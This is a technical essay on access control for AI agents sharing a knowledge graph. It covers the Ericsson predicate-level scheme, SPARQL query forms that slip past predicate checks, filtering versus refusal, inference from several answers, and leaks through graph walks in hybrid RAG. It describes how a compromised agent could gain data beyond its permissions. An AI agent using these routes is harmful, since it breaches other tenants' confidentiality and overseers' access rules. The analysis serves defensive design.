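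In a mobile network with agents from several vendors, if all grounding agents inherit the same permissions, each vendor's agent can read everything that any of them requires. An attacker who takes over one agent gains the same access. Abdelrazek and colleagues expect individual profiles to prevent this. They also cite the zero-trust principle that access to one resource should not automatically bring access to another.

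The proposed scheme still contains some inheritance. Under the 2025 rule, two agents with the same role receive the same default permissions unless someone has written an exception. A profile can also have a parent profile.

The 2026 version adds another route, because its check is a logical inference and not a simple lookup. For each predicate p in the query, the reasoner tests whether

G ∪ O ⊢ CanAccess(A, p)

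where G is the agent's profile, O is the security ontology (a shared vocabulary with logical rules), and ⊢ means that the two together imply the conclusion. Abdelrazek and colleagues say that this could allow a predicate if it is a sub-property, or more specific version, of something already authorized.

Suppose the operator defines a predicate `performance` and makes `throughput` and `predictedThroughput` its sub-properties. An agent with permission for `performance` could then read both. If someone later added `customerUsage` as a third sub-property, the agent would be able to read that too, with no change to its profile.

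It is safer to extend prohibitions automatically from a property to its sub-properties. *Policy-Based Access Control for an RDF Store* (Reddivari, Finin and Joshi, 2007) describes a system for RDF, the standard data model for triples. One of its example policies prohibits agents from seeing anyone's `salary`, and a second rule extends the prohibition to every sub-property of `salary`, so a new sub-property is hidden from the start.

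An operator that wants no inheritance could list every permitted predicate separately and exclude sub-property reasoning from the check. It would also have to check the facts the reasoner derives. If `throughput` is a sub-property of `performance`, a standard reasoner can derive `cell2 performance 120` from `cell2 throughput 120`. An agent that may read only `performance` would then see the throughput figure.

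### What the rule does not check

The left side of the 2026 rule includes the subject s and the object o, but the right side does not. If the rule allows the proposal agent to read `cell1 throughput 310`, it also allows `cell2 throughput 120` and every other throughput fact. Abdelrazek and colleagues describe their scheme as triple-level, but this check is predicate-level. The rule as written would be invalid in some rule languages because it draws a conclusion about every subject and object without restricting either.

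The 2025 version compares whole patterns, which could be more precise, but it does not define what counts as a match. Suppose a profile contains the pattern "`cell1`, `throughput`, any value" and an agent requests the throughput of every cell. If two patterns match whenever some triple fits both, the request passes because cell 1's throughput fits both, and the agent would also see the throughput of the other cells. A stricter definition, requiring the request to be at least as narrow as the profile's pattern, would block the request.

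The role condition is also weak, because nothing in the rule connects R to the predicate. Role(A, R) is true if the agent has any role at all. If `status` were in the proposal agent's profile by mistake, this condition would not catch the error. To catch it, the rule would need another condition, such as RoleMayUse(R, p).

The rule also omits the type of operation. The actuation agent may read `status` but must not write it, and CanAccess(A, p) cannot express the difference. The 2025 profile records which operations are allowed, so an implementer has the information but must add it to the check.

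The protection also depends on how the operator designs its vocabulary. The example has separate predicates for targets, measurements and approvals. If the operator recorded all of them with a general predicate such as `hasValue`, an agent with permission to read that predicate could read all three.

A similar problem arises when one predicate applies to different kinds of things. If the store later records the throughput of individual customers' lines, an agent that may read `throughput` can read those figures too. *VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that works out which data an approval depends on. The system handles this ambiguity by following a query from one type of object to the next and recording each field under the type that owns it. It would record a cell's throughput and a line's throughput as separate entries. An access check could do the same, or the operator could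 simply give the two measurements different predicates.

### What pruning needs to know

The rule ignores subjects and objects, so pruning has to separate one tenant's data from another's. Abdelrazek and colleagues describe this step only in outline. The reasoner examines how the returned triples relate to intents or network domains, then removes the triples that fall outside the agent's task. In the algorithm, the pruning function receives only the query results and the agent's context.

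That may not be enough information. If the proposal agent changed its query to return only `?t`, the results would be 310 and 120, without cell names. The pruning function could not determine which figure to remove unless it also had a record of which triples produced each row.

Calculated results are even harder to filter. W3C allows queries to return averages, and the average throughput of the two cells is 215. That figure combines both tenants' data, so there is no row to remove from the result. The restriction has to apply before the database calculates the average.

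A `CONSTRUCT` query builds new triples from stored data, and the agent that writes the query chooses their predicates. A throughput value could therefore come back under a different predicate. To prune such an answer correctly, the reasoner must trace each new triple to the stored facts it was built from.

A policy that covers subjects as well as predicates can take effect before a query runs. *Query Based Access Control for Linked Data* (Kirrane, Mileo and colleagues, 2020) describes rewriting the query to apply patterns that can hide one fact about one person. In its sample data, which includes three employees' salaries, a single pattern hides May Ryan's salary and leaves the other two visible. A similar pattern could hide cell 2's throughput without affecting cell 1's, whereas the predicate rule must allow both or neither.

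### Who decides what an agent needs

In the Ericsson scheme, each agent declares at registration which resources it needs. The reasoner checks that the declared resources have actual values, but this does not show that the agent needs them. The proposal agent could list all seven predicates by name and pass this check.

An agent might request more access than it needs even if nobody has attacked it. Vendors have an incentive to request broad access so that their products keep working after an update. Abdelrazek and colleagues intend the role to limit an agent's initial permissions, but their rules do not compare the agent's declared needs with a maximum for that role.

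The operator could set such a maximum and grant only the permissions on the agent's list that fall within it. The list could then narrow the agent's access but not extend it beyond the maximum. For the proposal role, the maximum might be the four predicates in the sample profile, with the permitted operation stated for each.

The role must come from a trustworthy source. In the 2025 scheme, the certificate contains a role, but another rule infers the role from the agent's function, which the agent may have declared. Abdelrazek and colleagues do not say which role takes precedence if the two differ. The certificate is the better source if its issuer checked the role, because the agent cannot change a signed certificate without invalidating it.

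### Finding every predicate in a query

The check covers only the predicates that the reasoner extracts. Extracting them is easy when a query contains only plain triple patterns, but SPARQL has several other ways to reach data. W3C defines all the forms in this table.

| Query form | Example | What the reasoner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence path | `:intentB :coversCell/:throughput ?t` | Check both predicates in the path |
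| Negated property set | `:action9 !:target ?o` | Treat it like a variable predicate |
| Subquery | A second `SELECT` inside the first | Check the inner patterns too |
| `EXISTS`, `NOT EXISTS` or `MINUS` | Return an action only if its status is "approved" | Check patterns that affect the answer without appearing in it |
| `DESCRIBE` | `DESCRIBE :action9` | Refuse it, or check every triple it would return |

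A property path is a short way to write a route through the graph. Variables can appear at the ends of a path but not inside it, so a check that looks only for variable predicates will miss a negated property set such as `!:target`, which matches every predicate except `target`. For action 9, it would return all three facts, including the approval. A reasoner that only collected the names in the path would find `target`, which the proposal agent may read, and allow a query that matches every other predicate.

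`DESCRIBE` queries can get past the check in a different way. The agent names a resource, and the database decides which facts to return, possibly including facts about related resources. The query may contain no triple patterns, so the algorithm would have nothing to check and would run it.

A query's conditions can reveal data that never appears in its results. Suppose the prediction agent asks for actions proposed for intent B with the status "approved", and the query returns `action9`. The result contains no `status` triple, but the agent now knows that the action is approved, even though it has no permission to read `status`.

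Kirrane and colleagues use a recursive algorithm to handle nested patterns. It checks the outer query, then the patterns inside every subquery, `EXISTS`, `NOT EXISTS` and `MINUS`. In one of their examples, the policy hides whom May Ryan works for. The query asks for the names of employees and their managers, and the `worksFor` pattern appears only in a subquery. The algorithm finds the pattern there and removes the row that pairs May Ryan with her manager. The Ericsson reasoner could search queries the same way, but it would refuse a forbidden query instead of rewriting it.

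An operator could start by accepting only plain triple patterns and refusing every other SPARQL form until the reasoner can analyse it. Agents would lose some convenience, but they could still write the sequence path in the table as two ordinary patterns.

### Protecting the profiles

The profiles are in the same store as the data they protect, so an agent that could write to its own profile could give itself access to more predicates. None of the agents in the example has permission to do this, but the reasoner must still check writes as well as reads. Abdelrazek and colleagues apply authorization to both in the 2025 scheme. The 2026 algorithm returns a set of results, so it specifies only how to check a read.

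The vocabulary also needs protection, because with sub-property inference, an agent that could declare `status` a sub-property of `throughput` could gain access to `status` without changing any profile. *Policy based access control for an RDF store*, an earlier outline by Reddivari, Finin and Joshi, addresses both risks. One of its rules prohibits agents from inserting triples that change the store's schema (the definitions of its classes and predicates). It also allows for meta-policies, which control changes to the stored policies.

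Registration remains a weak point even when agents cannot write to profiles directly, because the reasoner has permission to write them and bases them partly on what the agent declares. If the reasoner copies those declarations without checking them against a limit, it becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

### Earlier rules for individual triples

Reddivari and colleagues had already built a prototype called RAP, whose rules could handle some of what the Ericsson scheme leaves to pruning. Each rule permits or prohibits an agent's action on triples that match a pattern, and it can include a condition. For example, one rule lets an agent update a person's salary only if the agent is that person's supervisor.

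The same notation could restrict the proposal agent to cells that its assigned intent covers:

`permit(see(A, (C, throughput, ?))) :- existTriple(A, assignedTo, I) & existTriple(I, coversCell, C)`

Here A is the agent, C is the cell and I is the intent. The operator would add one fact to the store, `proposalAgent assignedTo intentA`. If the default is to prohibit access, the agent could then see cell 1's throughput but not cell 2's.

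Reddivari and colleagues also distinguish between seeing a triple and using it. An agent sees a triple if the triple appears in the answer, and uses it if the store relies on that triple to produce the answer. Under RAP, if the store derives a fact from two others, the agent must be allowed to see the derived fact and to use the two facts behind it. The same distinction would help with the prediction agent's question about approved actions, because that question uses `status` without showing it.

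RAP also checks the consequences of writes. When an agent asks to insert a triple, the system adds it temporarily, works out which new facts follow, and makes the change permanent only if the agent may add all of them. One intended policy would stop an agent from inserting a triple that allowed anyone to infer a patient's HIV status. The system considers only facts in the store and a limited set of logical rules, so it cannot account for what an agent knows from elsewhere.

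With these checks, the prototype's queries generally took about three times as long, depending on the size of the result, while the delay for inserting a single triple was negligible. The underlying software recorded only one derivation for each inferred fact, even when there were several, so RAP had to remove every triple the agent was not allowed to see or use before running a query. Reddivari and colleagues give no dataset sizes, and the software is almost twenty years old, so their result is a poor guide to the slowdown today.

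Abdelrazek and colleagues discuss this system and describe inheritance as a common limitation of work on access control for knowledge graphs. But RAP does not require inheritance, because it can restrict a rule to one agent and one triple. RelBAC does not always require it either, since one of Giunchiglia and colleagues' examples gives a single user permission to read a single film file. The Ericsson scheme mainly adds profiles that the reasoner creates when an agent registers, a vocabulary suited to telecommunications, and a check that fits into the reasoner network operators already use to manage intents.

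Neither Ericsson paper reports measurements from an implementation, so it is unknown how much delay the checks add, how often they refuse legitimate queries, or how well pruning separates tenants. Abdelrazek and colleagues call both versions scalable but have not tested this.

A table in the 2026 version compares the Ericsson scheme with role-based and relationship-based access control, and rates it highest for detail, context awareness and readiness for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. These are the authors' own ratings, and they give no scoring method. The table also lists the scheme as denying inheritance, although the scheme's inference check can let an agent use the sub-properties of a predicate it already has.

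## Filtering, refusing and what an answer still gives away

When a query involves data that an agent isn't allowed to read, the store can filter or refuse. Filtering means changing the query or its result so that the agent receives only permitted data, usually without telling it. Refusing means not running the query at all. The Ericsson scheme does both, refusing queries that use forbidden predicates and filtering out rows outside the agent's task. Filtering can mislead an agent that doesn't know its answer is incomplete, and a refusal can sometimes reveal the data it was meant to protect.

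### Query modification

Filtering goes back at least to INGRES, an early relational database from Berkeley. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, proposed changing each query before it runs into one that cannot break the rules. In their example, a user called Smith may see only the row about himself. If he asks for Jones's salary, INGRES adds his restriction to the condition he wrote:

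name = Jones AND name = Smith

No row satisfies both parts, so Smith gets an empty result.

Each access rule in INGRES lists some columns and sets a condition on the rows. INGRES collects all the columns a query uses, including those in its conditions, and finds the rules that cover them. It joins the conditions of those rules with OR, because meeting any one of them is enough, and adds the result to the query with AND. Stonebraker and Wong expected the overhead to be negligible in most cases, since the extra condition may let the database use an index it would otherwise ignore.

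The modified query can return less than the rules allow. Suppose Jones may see names, managers and salaries only for employees who earn more than their managers, and he asks for exactly those employees. His query compares each employee with their manager, and INGRES applies the restriction to both. He sees only the employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A simpler query for names and salaries would have given him the full list. Stonebraker and Wong knew about this and decided that a more precise algorithm was not worth the complexity.

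### The Truman and non-Truman models

Thirty years later, Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (2004). They called silent filtering the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero does not know his world is staged. In their non-Truman model, the database either runs a query exactly as written or refuses it.

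Oracle's Virtual Private Database is a commercial example of the Truman model. An administrator attaches a function to a table, and the function returns a condition, such as "the owner is the current user", which Oracle adds to every query on that table. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004), a set of seminar slides, illustrates the drawback. A student who may see only her own grades asks for the average of all grades. She receives the average of her own grades, with no indication that the database changed her query.

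A student would probably notice if filtering had made an answer misleading, but an agent may use the answer in the next step of its plan. Suppose the proposal agent, while working on intent A, asks which cells deliver less than 200 megabits per second. Cell 2 does, but it is outside the agent's scope, so the filtered answer is empty. The agent could conclude that no cell is slow and propose moving traffic onto cell 2.

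The non-Truman model avoids this error, but the database must then decide which queries are valid. Administrators write authorization views, which are stored queries that define what a user may see. A query is valid if the database could answer it from those views alone.

In *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, Zhang and Mendelzon show that whether a query is allowed can depend on the exact definition of validity. In their example, employee 88 has a view of everyone's progress on the projects that 88 works on, and asks who has reported progress on both XP1 and XP2. If 88 works on both projects, the view already contains the answer. But the query would fail a test that requires the view to be sufficient to answer it in every possible state of the database, because in some other state 88 might not work on them. Zhang and Mendelzon call this "unnecessarily harsh". Under conditional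 validity, which Rizvi and colleagues introduced, the view has to be sufficient only in states where the user's views have the same contents as now, so the query passes.

That flexibility takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Mendelzon proved that the query comparison their test relies on is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Their method can also expand one query into exponentially many, relative to the size of the query and the stored views.

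Whether a refusal reveals anything depends on what the check examines. The Ericsson predicate check uses only the query and the agent's profile, so it refuses a question about action 9's status whether or not the action is approved. The agent therefore learns only about its own permissions. An exact test of conditional validity is also safe because its outcome depends only on views the agent can already read.

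A check that consults hidden data, by contrast, can reveal something about that data. Suppose the store refused a query only when the result would include a hidden row. The proposal agent asks for cells below 200 and gets a refusal, then asks for cells below 100 and gets an empty answer. Together, the two responses reveal that some hidden cell delivers between 100 and 200.

For an agent that plans its own steps, a refusal based only on the query and the profile is often more useful than a silent filter, because the agent can detect that something is missing and request access or choose another plan. An operator that prefers to filter can attach a notice such as "results cover intent A only". The notice should accompany every answer, because one that appeared only when the filter had removed something would reveal that hidden rows exist.

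### Three tests for a filtered answer

Kirrane and colleagues, whose rewriting method can hide a single fact about one person, also describe how to test such a method. They compare it with deleting the forbidden data from a copy of the dataset and running the original query on the rest, which is slower but easy to trust.

Let D be the full dataset, P the policy, Q the query and DG the part of D that P permits. S(DG, Q) is the ordinary answer from the permitted part, and A(D, P, Q) is the answer from the method under test. The conditions must hold for every policy, query and dataset.

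| Test | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Everything in the answer occurs in the permitted data | r ∈ A(D, P, Q) ⟹ r ∈ DG |
| Sound | The answer has no result that the permitted data would not give | A(D, P, Q) ⊑ S(DG, Q) |
| Maximum | The answer is the same as the one from the permitted data | A(D, P, Q) ≡ S(DG, Q) |

A store that always returned nothing would be secure and sound. Only the maximum test rules it out.

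The sample data in the paper gives Joe Bloggs a salary of 60,000 and May Ryan and John Smyth 33,000 each. The policy hides May Ryan's. A query for the total would be:

`SELECT (SUM(?s) AS ?total) WHERE { ?p :salary ?s }`

Over all the data, the total is 126,000. The rewriting algorithm finds that the pattern `?p :salary ?s` could match the forbidden fact. It copies the pattern into a `FILTER NOT EXISTS` clause and adds a condition that picks out May Ryan:

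`SELECT (SUM(?s) AS ?total) WHERE { ?p :salary ?s FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?p :salary ?s FILTER (?p = :MRyan) } }`

The database drops each salary for which the inner pattern has a match, then adds up the rest to get 93,000. The original query would give the same total if May Ryan's salary were deleted, so the rewritten query passes the maximum test. Unlike pruning the finished result, this method can handle totals and averages, because it filters the salaries before the calculation.

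The secure test is weak by itself. Read literally, it would accept a row pairing May Ryan's name with 33,000, because her name is permitted and 33,000 occurs in the permitted data as John Smyth's salary. The soundness test would reject that row.

Kirrane and colleagues adapted their tests from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2007), in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, who defined all three differently. For Wang and colleagues, a method is secure if

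D ≡P D′ ⟹ A(D, P, Q) = A(D′, P, Q)

where D ≡P D′ means that two databases agree on everything the policy permits. In the example, changing May Ryan's salary to 50,000 must not change the answer. The filtered total passes, since it stays at 93,000, and the full total fails.

Their soundness test compares the answer with the true one, S(D, Q), instead of S(DG, Q). The filtered total of 93,000 is sound when compared with S(DG, Q), but it fails their test because the true total is 126,000. Their stricter definition is the relevant one for an agent that has to draw up a salary budget.

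Wang and colleagues' maximum test requires the answer to include everything that would be correct in every database with the same permitted data as the real one. No single salary total would be correct in all of those databases, so a store that met all three of their tests would mark the total as withheld.

The two definitions of soundness also differ on queries about what is absent. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier filtering system that replaced hidden values with blanks. A query listed all customers and subtracted those aged 25 or over. Nick was 34, but the policy hid his age, so the system did not subtract him and he appeared among the customers under 25. Their own method subtracts everyone who might be 25 or over, which removes him. They found it reasonably fast for tables of about 10,000 rows, but comparing the two lists takes a lot of computation.

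The same thing could happen in the network operator's store. Suppose a second vendor's agent is allowed to read `coversCell` and `proposedFor`, except for facts about action 9, and asks which intents have no proposed action. The correct answer is intent A. Because action 9 is hidden, the agent gets intents A and B, and may propose a second remedy for a cell that already has one.

Kirrane and colleagues tested their method on a generated dataset of 1,194 facts. They derived 19,104 denial rules from it and ran eleven queries for each rule. Queries using ordinary patterns, totals and other aggregates, subqueries or negation passed all three tests. Queries using property paths sometimes failed all three. A broader filter made these queries secure and sound but hid some permitted results.

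Two earlier rewriting methods did worse. One excluded a person by adding a condition on a variable. When a query named that person directly, there was no variable to restrict, and the method failed all three tests. The other made the restricted patterns optional. It leaked nothing, but it changed the meaning of the query and failed the sound and maximum tests.

Kirrane and colleagues acknowledge that `FILTER NOT EXISTS` can be expensive, although they do not publish timings.

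### Denied patterns and allowed predicates

In these experiments, the policy was a list of denied patterns, and everything else was visible. The Ericsson profile instead lists allowed predicates, and anything else is refused.

Only the allowed list follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, so it keeps a new predicate such as `customerUsage` hidden until someone grants access. Both kinds of list can expose new data under an existing predicate. Suppose a denied pattern hides cell 2's throughput from tenant 1's agents, and tenant 2 then gets cell 3. The pattern does not cover cell 3, and an allowed list that simply permits reading `throughput` would also expose it. A rule that permits only the cells under the agent's assigned intent would hide cell 3 without any change.

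Denied patterns are better for exceptions, such as hiding one salary out of three. An operator could allow only the predicates an agent needs and use denied patterns to hide particular facts under them. If the operator forgot a pattern, the mistake would expose only data under those predicates.

### Inference from several answers

Filtering every total has an obvious cost, because 93,000 is not what the company pays in salaries. An operator may therefore decide that agents can have the true total, since it names nobody. But an agent that may read the other two salaries can subtract them:

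126,000 − 60,000 − 33,000 = 33,000

The same calculation works on the radio cells. If the operator publishes the average throughput of 215 for its two cells, the proposal agent can double it and subtract cell 1's 310 to get cell 2's throughput of 120.

A minimum group size does not solve this. Stonebraker and Wong give a table of six salaries in which Evans earns 14,000. Even if the database answers only questions about more than two people, a user can ask for the average salary of the employees from Evans to the end of the alphabet (four people, 19,750) and of those after Evans (three people, about 21,667). The totals are 79,000 and 65,000, and the difference is Evans's salary.

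Both averages pass the size rule. A check limited to the current query cannot detect that its group differs from the earlier query's group by one person. Separate agents could also ask one question each and combine the answers through the shared store.

Wang and colleagues proved that none of this works against a method that meets their definition of security. If no single answer depends on hidden data, no combination of answers does, even when several users pool what they receive. To see why, suppose two databases differ only in data hidden from all of these users. Each answer is the same for both databases, so anything the users calculate from the answers is the same too. The system needs memory only when the operator lets some answers depend on hidden data, as with the true salary total.

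The theorem does not prevent good guesses. The prediction agent is not allowed to read `coversCell`, but it can see that action 9 is a remedy for intent B and that cell 2 is much slower than cell 1, so it can guess that intent B covers cell 2. It cannot be certain, because the store would have given the same answers if intent B covered cell 1. The agent can still be right most of the time, because operators usually propose remedies for slow cells.

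### What a write can reveal or corrupt

The choice between filtering and refusing also applies to writes. If an agent asks to delete several facts but isn't allowed to delete one of them, the store can return an error or silently leave that fact in place. Kirrane and colleagues chose to leave it in place silently, because an error would reveal to the agent that the fact exists.

Their tests for updates compare datasets instead of answers. Let DD be the denied part of the data and U(DG, Q) the permitted part after an ordinary update. The correct final state is U(DG, Q) ∪ DD, which is the updated permitted part together with the denied part, unchanged. A deletion method UD is secure if it removes nothing that should remain:

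r ∈ U(DG, Q) ∪ DD ⟹ r ∈ UD(D, P, Q)

An insertion method UI is secure if it adds nothing that should be absent:

r ∈ UI(D, P, Q) ⟹ r ∈ U(DG, Q) ∪ DD

"Maximum" again means that the two sides are equal. The soundness conditions for updates repeat the security conditions in a different notation, so in practice there are two tests, not three. The rewriting method passed both for every kind of update in the experiments.

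An update that is correct by this standard can still leave a damaged record. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to delete everything in the employee file about Joe Bloggs and May Ryan, but isn't allowed to delete May Ryan's salary. The file then contains a salary of 33,000 for an entry with no name. Similarly, if a clean-up agent tried to delete action 9 without permission to delete `status`, the triple `action9 status approved` would remain. If the proposal agent later reused the name `action9` for a new remedy, that remedy would appear to be already approved.

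These tests also don't cover what the agent learns from the response. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2015) builds its attacker model around that problem. Most earlier work assumed an attacker who only reads, and Wang and colleagues explicitly left out updates. In the 2015 model, the attacker can use any command available to ordinary users and knows the policy, the database structure and the procedures that run automatically after a change. The model includes rules for what the attacker can deduce from each result, error and change.

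Errors from a database's consistency rules can reveal hidden data. The evaluation agent may write `status` but not read it. Suppose the store allows only one status per action. If the agent tries to add a status to action 9 and gets an error, it learns that action 9 already has one. The store could avoid this leak by accepting the new status, but action 9 would then have two.

A successful write can also reveal hidden data. In an example from Guarnieri and colleagues, a user may add entries to one table and read a view of the entries that this table shares with a hidden one. If the user adds 27 and then sees it in the view, the hidden table contains 27. The policy permits both steps, but doing them in sequence leaks the data.

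Guarnieri and colleagues define two properties that a secure database should have. Database integrity means that the system accepts only changes that the policy authorises. Data confidentiality means that a user can deduce a fact only if it holds in every database history that the user cannot distinguish from the real one. The researchers tried five attacks on six widely used database systems, in versions now more than ten years old. None of the systems prevented either of the two attacks on confidentiality.

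One of the three integrity attacks, which worked on PostgreSQL, SQL Server and Firebird, is a confused deputy attack. A user with few permissions creates an automatic procedure that deletes protected data. The procedure runs with the permissions of whoever triggers it, so it takes effect when a more privileged user makes a routine change. A shared knowledge base that lets agents define such procedures would have the same weakness.

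Their own mechanism prevents all five attacks by refusing any command it cannot show to be safe. It overestimates what the user could learn, so it also refuses some harmless commands. Guarnieri and colleagues point out that no algorithm could avoid this completely for the query language they consider. They also assume that users do not collude, although they say the mechanism could be extended to cover collusion. Agents that share a store would need that extension, because they share it to exchange information.

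### Query history, limits on totals, and noise

The direct remedy for checks without memory is query auditing, in which the database keeps a record of its past answers and consults it before deciding whether to answer a new question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* says that auditing is flexible and releases more information than other protections. For example, an auditor could give out the salary total and later refuse one of the individual salaries needed for the subtraction.

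Stonebraker and Wong rejected this because it requires complex monitoring of the whole sequence of queries. With several agents, the monitoring has to cover all their queries together, since they can pool their answers. What one agent may learn then depends on what the others have already asked, so a compromised agent could ask enough questions to get the others' later queries refused.

An auditor's refusals can also leak information. Suppose all three employees earned 42,000, and an agent that knows the total of 126,000 asks for the highest salary. The answer, 42,000, would reveal all three salaries, so the auditor refuses. No other answer would reveal anyone's pay, so the agent can infer from the refusal that the highest salary is 42,000. The lecture *Query Auditing* describes simulatable auditors, which avoid this by deciding without looking at the hidden values. Such an auditor has to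 refuse the question whenever equal salaries are possible, so it would also refuse with the real salaries, even though the answer of 60,000 would not show who earns it.

Limits on totals need no record. For each type of calculation, Stonebraker and Wong let the administrator choose between two rules. The first applies the user's restriction inside every calculation, as in the 93,000 total. The second gives true figures for a whole table and applies the restriction only when the user adds a condition. Under the second rule, a user who may see only the toy department in their six-person table gets the true average of 18,500 for the whole company. Adding a condition that every employee meets oddly lowers the answer to 12,500, the toy department's average.

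According to Byun's slides, neither rule allows a violation. That claim is too strong for whole-table figures. One of them is the true salary total, and an agent that may read the other two salaries can subtract them from it to find May Ryan's.

*Query Auditing* also lists random noise as an alternative. If the store added noise with a standard deviation of 5,000 to the salary total, subtracting the other two salaries would reveal May Ryan's salary only to within about 5,000. But if the noise were fresh each time, an agent could repeat the question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the typical error to 500. To prevent this, the store would have to return the same noisy answer each time or limit the number of questions, and it would need a record of past queries to do either.

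Noise also makes decisions less reliable. Cell 1 delivers 310 against a target of 300. An agent that saw that figure with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 20) would judge the cell to be below target about 31% of the time.

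## Access checks in document search, graph search and generated database queries

The Ericsson reasoner can check a query because the query contains the predicates. Many agents instead ask a question in plain language, and other software turns it into a similarity search, a walk through a graph, or a statement in SQL, the usual query language of relational databases. The question "Why is throughput falling?" contains no predicates that a decision point could compare with the agent's profile, so the decision point has to check what the software does with the question.

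### Filtering before and after a similarity search

A document index returns the k passages closest in meaning to the question. This ranking doesn't depend on permissions, so another tenant's confidential report can come first if it fits the question best.

Suppose the operator adds six fault reports to its store, three about cell 1 and three about cell 2. The proposal agent, working on intent A, asks why throughput is falling, and k is 3. The reports about cell 2 will probably rank highest, because cell 2 is the slow one. If the filter runs after the search, it removes all three, and the agent gets nothing, although it was allowed to read the three reports about cell 1. If the filter runs first, the search ranks only the reports about cell 1 and returns all three.

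Filtering afterwards can also leak information. An agent that asks for three passages and gets none can infer that three hidden passages match its question better than anything it may read. By varying the question, it could learn what the hidden reports are about. The index could avoid this by fetching more passages until it has three permitted ones, but that takes longer and gives the same result as filtering first: what a search of the permitted passages alone would return. Kirrane and colleagues set the same standard for rewritten queries.

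Attribute-based access control suits this kind of filter. Each passage carries labels, such as its tenant and secrecy level, and the search considers only passages whose labels fit the attributes of the agent or user. The search service has to apply the filter. If the agent's own program added it to each request, an attacker who controlled the agent could leave it out.

Filtering first relies on copies of the permissions stored in the index, which can be out of date. If a document's owner withdraws someone's access, that person's agent can still read the passage until the index next copies the permissions. The alternative is to check permissions in the system that holds the original document, which is accurate but too slow to do for every document in a large collection.

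Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant, combines the two methods for documents in Microsoft SharePoint. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Quick copies SharePoint's permission lists each time it crawls the site. When a user asks a question, Quick uses the copied lists to select candidate documents. It then checks each candidate in SharePoint with the user's access token, and uses only those that the user can open at that moment.

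The live check corrects an outdated list only when the user has lost access since the last crawl, in which case the second stage removes the document. If the user has gained access, the first stage has already left the document out and the second stage cannot restore it, but for security a missing document is a better error than a leaked one.

AWS gives no figures for the delay or the number of documents that the second stage removes. The option is also easy to miss, because an administrator can turn it on only when creating the knowledge base. Both stages check what the user can access, not what the agent needs for its task, so an agent working for a director can retrieve everything the director can open. Answers that several people will read are a further problem, because the readers may have different permissions.

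### How a permitted document leads to a forbidden one

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text and gives it to a language model along with the question. After finding passages by similarity search, some systems also look up the names in those passages in a knowledge graph and follow the links to related material. This helps with questions whose answers lie in several documents, but the graph search may not apply the same access rules as the similarity search.

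Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured the result. The systems in the study work in four stages:

1. The similarity search returns the ten closest passages that the user may read.
2. An entity linker finds names in them, such as those of people, suppliers or machines, and matches each to a node in the graph.
3. The software walks outwards from those nodes, by default for up to two steps.
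4. It adds everything it reaches to the text that the model will read.

In the operator's store, a fault report about cell 1 might mention router R7, which also serves cell 2. The proposal agent is allowed to read that report. The walk goes from the report to the router, and then to tenant 2's report about cell 2. This happens without any attack, even though the check on the similarity search worked correctly.

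Thornton defines retrieval pivot risk as the probability that a query retrieves at least one item the user may not see. For a user u and a query q that retrieves the set S(q),

RPR(u) = Pr[some x in S(q) has tenant(x) ≠ tenant(u) or level(x) > level(u)]

where "level" is one of four degrees of secrecy, from public to restricted. The study used three collections. One was an artificial company archive of 1,000 documents from four tenants, with 40 people, suppliers, systems and other things that deliberately appear in the documents of more than one tenant. Another consisted of 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with five departments as the tenants. The last held 887 sections of annual reports that 20 American companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, with four industries as the tenants.

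| Collection | Queries that leaked, unchecked walk | Forbidden items per query | Items retrieved, unchecked walk | Queries that leaked, checked walk | Items retrieved, checked walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial archive | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 | 0% | 56 |
| Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 | 0% | 25 |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 | 0% | 22 |

The similarity search alone leaked nothing in any collection. Thornton did not test a graph search alone, but argues that one confined to a single tenant's part of the graph would also be safe. If so, the vulnerability comes from combining two components that are each secure.

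The first row covers 350 ordinary questions. Thornton wrote another 150 to draw out other tenants' data, and these caused leaks in 94.7% of cases, so an attacker caused leaks barely more often than an honest user. The rates for the two real collections show how closely their documents are connected, not how often real secrets would leak. The annual reports are public, and Thornton assigned their secrecy levels by section number. The levels in the Enron emails were based on keywords.

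Every leak took exactly two steps, from a permitted passage to a shared name and from that name to a forbidden passage. Nothing leaked when the walk was limited to one step. This is because these graphs connect passages through the names they mention. A graph with richer links between the names themselves could leak at greater depths.

Shared suppliers and employees were not the main cause. In just over half of the ordinary questions that leaked, the first step of the walk included none of the 40 deliberately shared names. The software had also picked out dates, sums of money and general terms, which connect documents that have little else in common. When Thornton rebuilt the archive without any of the 40 names, 93% of queries still leaked. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by listing sensitive shared names.

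Capping the size of the walk reduced leaks. Nothing leaked with a cap of 25 nodes, but about 66% of queries leaked with a cap of 50 and about 93% with a cap of 100. The cap works only because the walk happens to stop before it reaches forbidden material, which might be closer in a different graph. The cap also applies to each query separately, and *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that a larger share of a graph's entities and relationships leaked as the number of queries rose from 50 to 250.

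### What the check on each step does

The remedy in the last two columns of the table is an attribute-based rule for every node v that the walk reaches:

auth(u, v) = (tenant(v) = tenant(u)) ∧ (level(v) ≤ level(u))

Thornton calls this per-hop authorization, although the software in the study finishes the graph traversal before removing nodes that fail the access check. The median query took 26.5 milliseconds with the check and 26.7 without it.

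The fall to zero is unsurprising because the rule tests the same two labels that the risk measure counts, so any correct implementation should score zero when the labels are right. The more informative results are the leak rates without the check, the negligible delay, and the amount of permitted material that the check discards. In the artificial archive, an unchecked query retrieved 94 permitted items on average, and the check kept only 56. The missing items are the names, because a node such as "router R7" belongs to no tenant, so its tenant label is empty and it fails the test.

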